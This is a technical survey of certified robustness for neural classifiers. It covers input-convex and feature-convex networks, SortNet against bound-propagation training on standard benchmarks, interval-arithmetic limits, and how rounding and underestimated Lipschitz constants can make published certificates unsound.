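ReLU networks have kinks, where the gradient does not exist. At a kink x, any plane that touches the function at x and never rises above it can replace the tangent plane, and its slope is called a subgradient. For example, x + ReLU(2x − 2) has a kink at x = 1, where every slope from 1 to 3 is a subgradient. The score there is 1, so the slope of 3 gives a radius of 1/3, while the slope of 1 gives the exact radius, 1. Liu, Hu and Peng (2026) point out in *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* that automatic differentiation software returns only one slope at such a point. They recover the whole set of subgradients for a related kind of convex network to minimise it more reliably.

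### Why the other class gets no such bound

At an input of the other class, g(x) is zero or negative, and a certificate must prove that it stays there. This requires an upper bound on the score at nearby inputs, but a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. The functions x₁² + x₂² − 1 and 100(x₁² + x₂²) − 1 both have value −1 and gradient zero at the origin. The first becomes positive beyond a distance of 1 and the second beyond 0.1, so no formula that uses only the value and the gradient can give the right radius for both.

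A convex score on a polytope is never larger than its largest value at the corners, so evaluating it at every corner gives an upper limit. An ℓ1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, so 6,144 evaluations would certify one ℓ1 radius for a CIFAR-10 image of the unprotected class. An ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners, which is far too many to check.

Changing the sign of the score does not provide certificates for the other class either. The function −g is concave and lies below its tangent planes, so the tangent bound still applies only where g is positive. A designer has to train a new convex network with the labels swapped to certify the other class.

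### Adding a feature map

The inputs that an input-convex classifier assigns to the unprotected class form a convex set. Suppose one class lies in a cluster around the origin and the other surrounds it in a ring. A convex network can protect the ring, since a disc covers the cluster and leaves out the ring. It cannot protect the cluster, because any convex set that contains the whole ring also contains the cluster.

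Pfrommer and colleagues get around this by applying the convex network to a feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant L, and call the combination a feature-convex classifier. A feature radius divided by L is an input radius, so the certified radius becomes

g(φ(x)) / (L ‖∇g(φ(x))‖q).

The feature map is φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the dataset's average value for each colour channel. It doubles the number of features. If the input changes by δ, the i-th entry of each half of φ(x) changes by at most |δᵢ|, so the Lipschitz constant L of φ is at most 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

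With μ = 0, the score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is linear in these features and therefore convex in them, although it has a peak as a function of x. It is positive inside a diamond around the origin, so the cluster can now be the sensitive class. At the origin, the score is 1 and its gradient in feature space is (0, 0, −1, −1). The certified radius is 0.5 in all three norms, while the true distances are 1 in ℓ1, 0.71 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞.

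Amos and colleagues also describe partially convex networks, which are convex in some inputs and unrestricted in the rest. The tangent argument applies only to the convex inputs, so such a network could certify predictions against an attacker who cannot alter the others.

### Training

Pfrommer and colleagues train with the usual classification loss and no simulated attacks. During training, they reset negative hidden weights to zero and penalize the size of the gradient, since a smaller gradient means a larger radius. On CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, raising the weight of this penalty from 0 to 0.01 increased the radii but lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 65.8%.

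Standard weight initialization methods assume an average of zero, which non-negative weights cannot have unless they are all zero. Pfrommer and colleagues start with positive values up to a limit of 0.003 or 0.005, and say that a more principled choice would be valuable. *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) addresses that problem.

Their convolutional networks leave out the direct connections from the input and instead add each hidden layer's input to its output, which also preserves convexity. Only the first convolution can then have negative weights, and giving it a larger filter generally improved their results.

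### Results on four two-class problems

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their classifiers on four tasks, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

- **MNIST:** telling the digit 3 from the digit 8.
- **Malimg:** telling one family of malware from a mixture of 24 others. Each file is a grey image of 512 × 512 pixels, with one pixel per byte.
- **Fashion-MNIST:** telling shirts from T-shirts.
- **CIFAR-10:** telling cats from dogs, with cats as the sensitive class.

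The MNIST and Malimg models are small networks with two hidden layers and no feature map. The feature map helped little on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 60.2% to 72.6% with cats as the sensitive class and from 66.4% to 72.4% with dogs, but the radii were generally smaller because they are divided by L.

The baselines include randomized smoothing with three kinds of noise. Splitting noise is a variant of smoothing that gives deterministic ℓ1 certificates, and α,β-CROWN is a bound-propagation verifier. A network of orthogonal layers has built-in ℓ2 certificates, and an ℓ∞-distance network has built-in ℓ∞ certificates. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and the average time to certify one input. Clean accuracy is about equal for the two classes.

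| Method | MNIST | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 99.0%, 0.002 s | 97.9%, 0.003 s | 83.1%, 0.002 s | 68.0%, 0.002 s |
| Smoothing, Gaussian | 99.8%, 2.2 s | 98.0%, 112 s | 80.5%, 2.4 s | 65.0%, 5.8 s |
| Smoothing, Laplacian | 99.8%, 2.2 s | 98.0%, 115 s | 82.1%, 2.5 s | 66.6%, 5.8 s |
| Smoothing, uniform | 99.6%, 2.2 s | 98.4%, 112 s | 80.7%, 2.4 s | 67.2%, 5.8 s |
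| Splitting noise | 98.4%, 0.6 s | 98.6%, 995 s | 85.8%, 0.2 s | 73.0%, 0.8 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2%, 6.1 s | 97.7%, 6.1 s | 83.9%, 6.4 s | 61.6%, 9.1 s |
| Orthogonal layers | 100%, 0.0005 s | – | 87.5%, 0.05 s | 76.1%, 0.04 s |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 100%, 0.14 s | – | 79.4%, 0.12 s | – |

Feature-convex networks certify about a thousand times faster than Gaussian smoothing on the small images and tens of thousands of times faster on Malimg. Their speed advantage over other models with built-in certificates is much smaller, and on MNIST the orthogonal network was faster. The distance network's certification time comes from a search over radii, which a pure distance network does not need.

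In ℓ1, the feature-convex radii were similar to or larger than those of every baseline on all four tasks. On Malimg, they were about 100 times larger than those from smoothing, and only α,β-CROWN came close. In ℓ2, they were generally a little smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. In ℓ∞, they were comparable to those from smoothing and α,β-CROWN, but the distance networks certified much larger radii on both tasks that included them.

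Pfrommer and colleagues also trained a network for every ordered pair of MNIST digits. For the easiest pairs, the median certified radius was about 20 in ℓ1, 3 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius is half the 0.3 at which ℓ∞-distance networks certify 93% of test images in all ten classes. The pair 3 and 8 was among the hardest. Swapping the sensitive class usually changed the radii little, with exceptions such as the pair 1 and 9.

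The certificates are strong in ℓ1 because each radius is the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient. For ℓ1, that norm is the gradient's largest absolute entry, which tends to shrink as images gain pixels and the classifier relies less on each one. For ℓ∞, it is the sum of the absolute entries. If all 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image had the same magnitude, the ℓ1 radius would be 3,072 times the ℓ∞ radius.

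The comparison favours feature-convex networks in some respects. The orthogonal and distance networks had to convert their certificates to ℓ1 from another norm. Because α,β-CROWN slows down sharply as networks grow, Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on a network with a single hidden layer. They trained that network against ℓ∞ attacks and verified it with a limit of 30 seconds. The distance network is missing from the CIFAR-10 column because its accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. But the orthogonal network classified 76.1% of the cats and dogs correctly, eight points more than the feature-convex network, and its certificates cover both classes.

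For Malimg, a certified radius just above 100 covers arbitrary edits to any 100 bytes, because changing one byte's value changes the image by at most 1 in ℓ1. But inserting a single byte near the start of a file shifts all the later bytes, which can change the image by far more. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore call this certificate mainly illustrative. The test also included no harmless programs, because licences generally prevent researchers from distributing them, so it doesn't show how often a real malware detector would raise false alarms.

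### What a convex classifier can separate

Pfrommer and colleagues call two sets of points convexly separable if some closed convex set contains every point of the unprotected class and none of the sensitive class. They prove that an input-convex ReLU network can classify any finite, convexly separable dataset perfectly. The order of the classes matters because a convex set can contain a cluster without the ring of points surrounding it, but cannot contain the whole ring without the cluster.

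A finite dataset is separable exactly when no sensitive point lies in the convex hull of the unprotected class, which is the set of all weighted averages of that class's points. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to rebuild every CIFAR-10 cat in the training set as a weighted average of all 5,000 training dogs, and every dog as an average of the cats. No attempt came close, as the smallest ℓ1 error was 52 and a typical cat was 6.65 from its reconstruction in ℓ2. So there is an input-convex network with perfect training accuracy on cats and dogs, whichever class is sensitive.

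Without a feature map or data augmentation, the input-convex networks reached a training accuracy of 73.4% with cats as the sensitive class and 77.2% with dogs. Test accuracy was 57.3% and 63.9%, respectively. The paper poses training an input-convex network to 100% accuracy on these images as an open problem.

A solution may not help much on new images. For example, a classifier could use the distance to the hull of the training dogs as its score. It would label every training image correctly, and since the ℓ2 certificate is exact for a distance, a typical training cat would have a certified radius of 6.65, which is 47 times the usual test radius of 36/255. But Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier findings that no CIFAR-10 test image is a weighted average of training images, so every test dog would lie outside the hull and the classifier would label it a cat. A useful convex region has to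 extend well beyond the training dogs without including new cats, and convex separability of the training data does not show that such a region exists.

Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the separability to high dimension. They consider M sensitive and N unprotected points with entries drawn at random between −1 and 1. If all the sensitive points have smaller values than all the others in even one coordinate, a convex slab separates the classes. For a given coordinate, this happens with probability M!N!/(M + N)!, so in d dimensions the points are convexly separable with probability at least

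1 − (1 − M!N!/(M + N)!)^d.

With five points in each class, the chance per coordinate is 1/252, so in 1,000 dimensions the probability of separability is at least 98%. The bound is useless for large datasets because with 5,000 images per class, the chance per coordinate is about 10^−3008. The theorem's second part guarantees separability when d is at least M + N, but that would require 10,000 dimensions here, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The theorem therefore illustrates the effect of dimension but does not explain the result for cats and dogs.

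### More classes and nonconvex scores

Ordinary multiclass classifiers compare one score per class. If all the scores are convex, the gap between two of them is a difference of convex functions, which need not be convex or concave, so the tangent bound fails. Such differences are far more flexible than convex functions, and *CDiNN* (2021) proposes neural networks of this form. A certificate for these networks would also need an upper bound on the function being subtracted, for example from its Lipschitz constant.

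Pfrommer and colleagues describe two designs that keep a certificate for one sensitive class among many. The first gives the sensitive class a convex score and every other class a concave one. The sensitive score minus any other class's score is then convex, and the smallest of the tangent radii for these differences is a certified radius.

The second design uses two classifiers in sequence. A feature-convex network decides whether the input belongs to the sensitive group, and any other classifier then picks the class within that group. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on Malimg, using one malware family as a stand-in for harmless programs and 24 others as the sensitive group. Overall accuracy was 96.5%. The certificate guarantees that a small change to a file cannot make the system treat it as harmless, but the change could still alter which family the system assigns.

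Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, extend one-sided certification to nonconvex scores. They show that every ReLU network with a single output can be written as

g(x) = minᵢ gᵢ(x),

where each gᵢ is the maximum of several linear functions and is therefore convex. The unprotected region is then a union of convex sets, which can have almost any shape. If the score is positive at x, every piece is positive there, so the smallest of the pieces' tangent radii is a valid certificate.

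Under mild technical conditions, Anderson and colleagues go further and use a single convex program to compute the exact minimum of g over a convex set of allowed changes, along with the attack that attains it. The running time is polynomial in the size of the min-max form, not the original network. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no method can convert every network to this form in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their approach therefore suits models that have the min-max form from the start. Anderson and colleagues tested it on a control problem and on MNIST, and left models with several outputs to future work.

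## Accuracy and cost compared with networks trained by bound propagation

Under ℓ∞ attacks on images, distance networks and SortNet certify more than tree ensembles or convex networks. Their main competitors are ordinary ReLU networks trained by bound propagation. Researchers usually compare the two families on MNIST at radii 0.1 and 0.3, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and on two harder datasets, TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, at 1/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels. ImageNet64 contains all of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, but with each image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

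### The comparison in 2022

When Zhang and colleagues introduced SortNet in 2022, they reran most earlier methods with the official code on one type of graphics processor. The next table uses results from 2022 to compare SortNet with the best network that bound propagation alone could certify. That network was trained with either IBP, using the improved initialization that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021, or CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds during training. For CIFAR-10, the table also includes COLT, a 2020 method by Balunović and Vechev that certifies with a mixed-integer program.

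| Benchmark and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time per epoch | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.84% | 97.95% | 35 s | – |
| | SortNet | 99.01% | 98.14% | 11 s | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67% | 93.10% | 35 s | – |
| | SortNet | 98.46% | 93.40% | 11 s | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 87 s | 7 s |
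| | COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 252 s | about 28 hours |
| | SortNet with head | 67.72% | 56.94% | 13 s | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 34.97% | 70 s | 4 s |
| | COLT | 51.7% | 27.5% | 252 s | about 28 hours |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | 14 s | 8 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.71% | 17.64% | 284 s | – |
| | SortNet with head | 25.69% | 18.18% | 156 s | – |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 16.23% | 8.73% | 16,269 s | – |
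| | SortNet with head | 14.79% | 9.54% | 2,192 s | – |

SortNet's certificates come from its margin. In the rows marked "with head", a small ordinary network follows SortNet, and interval bounds cover that added network.

SortNet beat networks trained by bound propagation alone on every benchmark, by the widest margin on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues suggested that designing Lipschitz models might be a better route to ℓ∞ certificates than devising bounds for other networks. COLT was the exception, certifying 3.6 points more than SortNet at 2/255 but 12.9 points less at 8/255. COLT also did worse at the larger radius on MNIST, where its certified accuracy fell from 97.1% at 0.1 to 85.7% at 0.3.

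### Training loosely and verifying afterwards

Later methods built on COLT, which combines attacks with bounds during training and leaves the proof of robustness to a computationally intensive verifier. An attack may miss the worst change to a training image and so underestimate the worst-case loss, while IBP overestimates it. Training on a value between these two estimates constrains the network less than IBP does, and the network can still be verified.

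A method called CC-IBP, for example, trains on

(1 − α) × (score gap under attack) + α × (IBP's lower bound on the gap).

In the earlier IBP example with a small ReLU network, the worst attack lowers the score to 0.1, while IBP's lower bound is −0.1. CC-IBP would train on a score of 0 with α = 0.5 and 0.098 with α = 0.01, which is close to the 0.1 it would use without IBP.

The blended value can't prove robustness because it is not a bound. Branch-and-bound is used to prove robustness after training. It splits the problem into cases, as in the exact calculation for the small network, but only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

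Other methods find the intermediate value differently:

- SABR applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole perturbation set.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the remaining ones. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP blends the two losses instead of the two score gaps.

The newest methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained only on attacked images. Such a network is accurate and hard to attack, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about its robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains a CC-IBP network to produce features similar to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which instead trains the network to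 give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image.

AD-CERT's targets are finite, whereas the usual loss on attacked images keeps falling as the score gap grows. For example, if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the best gap between their scores is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Melis and colleagues suggest finite targets make training smoother.

### Results up to 2026

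Researchers had often compared bound-propagation training methods using different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) re-evaluated the methods in one software library with systematic tuning. Almost all improved on their published results, but the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably.

The next table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent.

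| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 98.87, 98.26 | 98.54, 93.80 | 67.49, 55.99 | 48.51, 35.28 | 26.77, 19.82 | – |
| SABR | 99.08, 98.40 | 98.66, 93.68 | 77.86, 63.61 | 52.71, 35.34 | 30.58, 20.96 | 20.33, 12.39 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 99.16, 98.52 | 98.56, 93.95 | 77.05, 64.21 | 49.96, 35.25 | 30.63, 22.31 | – |
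| MTL-IBP | 99.18, 98.37 | 98.74, 93.90 | 78.82, 64.41 | 54.28, 35.41 | 35.97, 27.73 | – |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.55, 64.60 | 55.13, 35.52 | 43.78, 27.88 | 28.17, 13.96 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25, 98.53 | 98.85, 93.98 | 79.21, 65.08 | 53.69, 35.84 | 40.06, 28.19 | – |
| SortNet (2022) | 99.01, 98.14 | 98.46, 93.40 | 67.72, 56.94 | 54.84, 40.39 | 25.69, 18.18 | 14.79, 9.54 |

The figures come from several verifiers. Melis and colleagues certified AD-CERT with α,β-CROWN. De Palma used a branch-and-bound program called OVAL for CC-Dist, with bounds from α,β-CROWN and a limit of 600 seconds per image. SABR's ImageNet64 figure comes from an earlier study by De Palma and colleagues, who also used OVAL but allowed 1,800 seconds. The other figures in the first four rows come from *CTBENCH*'s certification procedure.

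Among these results, AD-CERT leads on MNIST, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-Dist leads on ImageNet64, where Melis and colleagues did not test AD-CERT. SortNet's 2022 result is still the best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.6 points ahead of AD-CERT.

With better tuning and certification than in 2022, even plain IBP now beats SortNet at both MNIST radii and on TinyImageNet, and comes within a point of it at 2/255. Much of SortNet's original lead was therefore due to weak baselines. At 8/255, however, the retuned IBP network gained only 0.3 points, so SortNet has kept much more of its lead there.

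The order among the ReLU networks is less certain, because their differences are often smaller than the effects of chance or tuning. When De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at 8/255, its certified accuracy averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way, so AD-CERT's 0.3-point lead over the CC-Dist run in the table means little. On TinyImageNet, SABR's certified accuracy is 20.96% in *CTBENCH* but averages 26.46% in De Palma's runs. That 5.5-point difference is larger than the gap between De Palma's SABR and the leader.

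### Why the order depends on the radius

The best loosely trained network certifies 9.1 points more than retuned IBP at 2/255, but only 0.6 points more at 8/255. One explanation is that a larger radius makes verification harder. Quadrupling the radius makes every interval in the first layer four times as wide, so more ReLUs could be either active or inactive, and branch-and-bound has more cases to check. Training then has to rely more on IBP to keep the network verifiable. De Palma's settings fit this explanation, with α rising from 0.01 at 2/255 to 0.5 at 8/255.

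Methods that rely mostly on attacks do particularly badly at the larger radius. IBP-R trains on attacked images and adds a penalty for ReLUs that could be active or inactive. It certifies 62.0% at 2/255 but 27.6% at 8/255. The 8/255 result is almost the same as COLT's and well below plain IBP's.

A better verifier would not be enough to close the gap to SortNet, though. Melis and colleagues attacked their finished networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At 8/255, AD-CERT correctly classified 36.7% of the images under attack and certified 35.8%. Even a perfect verifier would therefore leave this network at least 3.7 points below SortNet's certified accuracy. Any accuracy given up for verifiability at this radius is lost during training.

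De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. If so, the limitations probably apply to networks that can be verified, since ReLU networks in general resist attacks well at this radius. AD-CERT's teacher has 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.8% and 41.5% for SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues tested with a weaker attack. The teacher's 42.0% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, but these results give no evidence that SortNet is more robust. SortNet's advantage is that almost all of its robustness can be proved.

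At 2/255, SortNet correctly classifies 57.8% of the test images under attack, so its accuracy would keep it more than seven points below AD-CERT even with an exact certificate. The next table shows clean accuracy separately from the share of correct predictions that each network certifies. The bound-trained network is CC-Dist on ImageNet64 and AD-CERT elsewhere.

| Benchmark | SortNet: clean | SortNet: share certified | Bound-trained: clean | Bound-trained: share certified |
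|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.7% | 84% | 79.2% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.8% | 74% | 53.7% | 67% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.7% | 71% | 40.1% | 70% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.8% | 65% | 28.2% | 50% |

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the two networks certify similar shares of their correct predictions, and the bound-trained network wins because it makes more of them. At 8/255 their clean accuracies are about equal, and SortNet wins because it certifies a larger share. (The shares are harder to compare on ImageNet64, because SortNet classifies so few images correctly that these are probably the easier ones.)

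The size of the radius cannot fully explain why the order reverses on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.3 on MNIST is more demanding, since it is much closer to the limit set by class separation than 8/255 is on CIFAR-10, yet retuned IBP and AD-CERT both beat SortNet there. The reversal is based on only two radii, 2/255 and 8/255, so these results do not show where between them the order changes.

### A three-point limit on interval bounds

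Theoretical results also distinguish the two families. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any neural network that classifies just three points, interval analysis fails to prove some valid specification over those points. Here, a specification states the label the network must give throughout a region around each point.

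A small example shows how such a failure arises. Put points of class A at −2 and 2 on a line and a point of class B at 0. The classes are 2 apart, so no classifier can be robust beyond radius 1 at all three points. Consider a ReLU network that predicts B when the score

1 − k × ReLU(x − a) − k × ReLU(−x − a), with k = 1/(1 − a),

is positive, for some a from 0 up to but not including 1. The score is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so the true radius is 1 at every point.

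When IBP is applied around 0 with a radius r larger than a, each ReLU has an upper bound of r − a. The first reaches it at x = r and the second at x = −r. IBP subtracts both bounds at once, although x cannot be at both ends, and gets a lower bound of 1 − 2k(r − a). This is positive only if r is below (1 + a)/2. IBP therefore certifies radii up to 0.5 with a = 0 and up to 0.9 with a = 0.8. With a = 0.98 it reaches 0.99, but the score's slope is then 50. For each of these networks, IBP fails to certify some radii below 1, although it can come closer to 1 with another network.

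A distance network can cover all of these radii at once. A two-layer distance network can reproduce the nearest-neighbour scores at the three stored points, as it can for any finite dataset. The margin at each point is then 2, so the certified radius is 1.

Mirman and colleagues show a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at radius α. The number of points needed is of order 1/α. The same dataset rules out a proof for every such network, whereas in the three-point theorem the unprovable specification can depend on the network.

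The three-point theorem is little help in predicting which model will do better on photographs. Benchmarks test one fixed radius below the limit set by class separation, and for any such radius in the example, IBP can certify some network. The theorem also applies only to interval analysis. A verifier that considers positive and negative x separately proves the full radius in the example, because only one ReLU can be nonzero in each case. The theorem concerns stored points rather than new images, where plain IBP now certifies slightly more than SortNet even on MNIST at radius 0.3.

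### Time to train and time to certify

SortNet has short epochs, but rough totals show no large advantage in training time over current methods. In 2022, the smaller of its two versions took 715 seconds per epoch on ImageNet64, about 22 times less than CROWN-IBP, and reached 9.02% certified accuracy. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. The improved distance network takes 18.9 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 and trains for 1,300 epochs, or about 6.8 hours. De Palma trained CC-Dist for 160 or 260 epochs, in roughly five hours. On ImageNet64, the larger SortNet took four days on two graphics processors, and CC-Dist took about four days on one. These totals are only roughly comparable because the hardware differed. CC-Dist and AD-CERT also need a teacher, which De Palma trained for 30 epochs on most datasets and 100 on TinyImageNet.

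Certification time differs far more. SortNet certifies the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 8 seconds, or 0.8 milliseconds each. IBP takes 4 seconds for the same test set, so fast certification does not require a special architecture. The long certification times come from branch-and-bound. For CC-Dist, verification took up to eight hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 12 days on ImageNet64, an average of 21 seconds per image. That average includes images that OVAL settled quickly, since De Palma first tried an attack and bounds that were faster to compute.

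De Palma acknowledges that branch-and-bound is too slow for real-time use. A laboratory can still use it to compute a benchmark score, but a system that must check each new input before acting on a prediction cannot wait that long. A verifier also checks only one radius at a time. Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier could find the largest certifiable radius by repeatedly halving an interval. With eight steps and a limit of 600 seconds per step, that could take 80 minutes for one image.

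If certificates must be available within milliseconds, the fair comparison for SortNet on CIFAR-10 in the accuracy table is with networks that bound propagation certifies by itself. Loosely trained networks then lose much of their advantage, because many of their certificates depend on the verifier splitting the problem into cases.

### Other differences between the models

The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the built-in certificate. The main SortNet models are fully connected, while the recent ReLU methods use a seven-layer convolutional network. This difference could explain much of SortNet's lower clean accuracy at small radii, although the convolutional hybrid of a distance network did no better than the fully connected one.

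The ReLU methods have also received more work since 2022. *CTBENCH* retuned them, and training with a teacher then improved them again, while the later tables repeat SortNet's original results. De Palma proposes training 1-Lipschitz networks with a teacher but leaves the experiment to future work. The choice of teacher can matter a lot. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher at 2/255, its certified accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 64.6% in De Palma's study. They attribute most of the difference to the teacher and accept that further tuning might narrow it.

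De Palma also tuned CC-Dist on the images used for the final evaluation, as earlier studies had done. This makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic, because some settings may suit those images by chance. The effect is unlikely to explain a lead of eight or ten points, but it could change the order of methods separated by a few tenths of a point.

Extra training data could widen SortNet's lead at 8/255. De Palma notes that SortNet improves further at that radius when it also trains on images from a generative model. CC-Dist and AD-CERT used only the original training images, so comparing them with that version of SortNet would not separate the effect of the extra data from that of the architecture.

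The number of classes may also matter. The training scheme that gave distance networks 40.06% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 11.04% on TinyImageNet, with 12.57% clean accuracy. An older hybrid with a small ordinary head certified 16.31%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the newer scheme does not suit datasets with many classes, and their best SortNet results on both large datasets also use an ordinary head. But the radius and image size also differ from those used for CIFAR-10, so these results do not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

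Raising certified accuracy can lower clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on IBP in AD-CERT from 0.05 to 0.0005. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, because the verifier could no longer prove much of the robustness. Also on TinyImageNet, CC-Dist has 3.7 points higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT and 0.3 points lower certified accuracy, so a user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer CC-Dist.

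## What a computed certificate does and does not guarantee

A deployed classifier can certify its predictions but has no labels to check whether they are correct. It also computes its certificates with rounded numbers, while the theorems behind them assume exact arithmetic.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

The margin certificate uses only the class scores and the Lipschitz constant, not the true label, so a program can compute a radius for any input. A wrong prediction with a large margin therefore also gets a large radius. Measuring certified accuracy, however, requires a labelled test set.

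Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained ReLU networks for ℓ2 robustness and counted certified predictions with and without checking them against the labels. The last column is calculated from the two counts.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified, right or wrong | Certified and correct | Certified predictions that are wrong |
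|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, 78% of certified predictions are correct, compared with 40% of uncertified ones. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a prediction on this dataset is correct, but it proves only that the prediction is stable.

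### Rounding in the scores and the margin

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. The effect of rounding is easier to see on an imaginary computer that keeps only three. It computes the linear score x₁ + x₂ − 100 from left to right and predicts the first class if the score is positive.

For the input (100, 0.6), the true score is 0.6. The absolute values of the weights add up to 2, so the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.3. But the computer rounds 100.6 to 101, gets a score of 1 and reports a radius of 0.5. Lowering both entries by 0.4 gives (99.6, 0.2), which has a score of −0.2, so an attack succeeds inside the reported radius.

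Rounding can also change the prediction itself. For (100, 0.4), the computer rounds 100.4 to 100 and gets a score of 0 instead of 0.4, so it does not predict the first class. A correct certificate for the exact function does not rule out this error.

Real rounding errors are far smaller, but an attacker can search for inputs where they change the prediction. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found such inputs within the certified radius. They found them for linear models, whose radius formula is exact and so leaves no margin for rounding error, and for a neural network with a conservative radius from a well-known verifier.

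Rounding also affects the measured size of a change. A weak threat model requires only that the size computed by ordinary software be within the radius, while a strong one requires the exact size to be within it. Attacks succeeded less often under the strong model, but some still succeeded, which a valid certificate would rule out.

Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic as a defence. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the three-digit example, 100.6 becomes the interval from 100 to 101, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A safe radius has to use the lower bound, which is 0 here, so the program gives no certificate.

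### Lipschitz constants that are too small

An error in the Lipschitz constant can do much more damage, because the program divides the whole margin by it. Programs often estimate the ℓ2 constant of a weight matrix M by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by MᵀM. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. Since M stretches no vector by more than the true constant, the estimate approaches that constant from below. Stopping early can therefore underestimate the constant, which makes the certified radius too large.

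Gram iteration approaches the constant from above. Each step replaces the current matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the constant. After n steps, the method computes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than that matrix's constant. It then takes n more square roots to undo the squaring. The next table compares the two methods on the matrix that maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁, x₂), whose true constant is 2.

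| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration started from (0, 1), it would return 1 however long it ran.

Tobler and colleagues found a more serious underestimate in the published code for GloRo, a 2021 method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that trains networks with bounded Lipschitz constants. At each step of power iteration, the code rescales the vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. For a layer whose only weight is 10⁻⁵, the vector's length is 10⁻¹⁰ after one step, so the added number is ten times the length. The code estimated this layer's Lipschitz constant as 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, below the true 10⁻⁵.

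Someone could exploit this flaw without changing what a network computes. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves the output the same. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy. The GloRo code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

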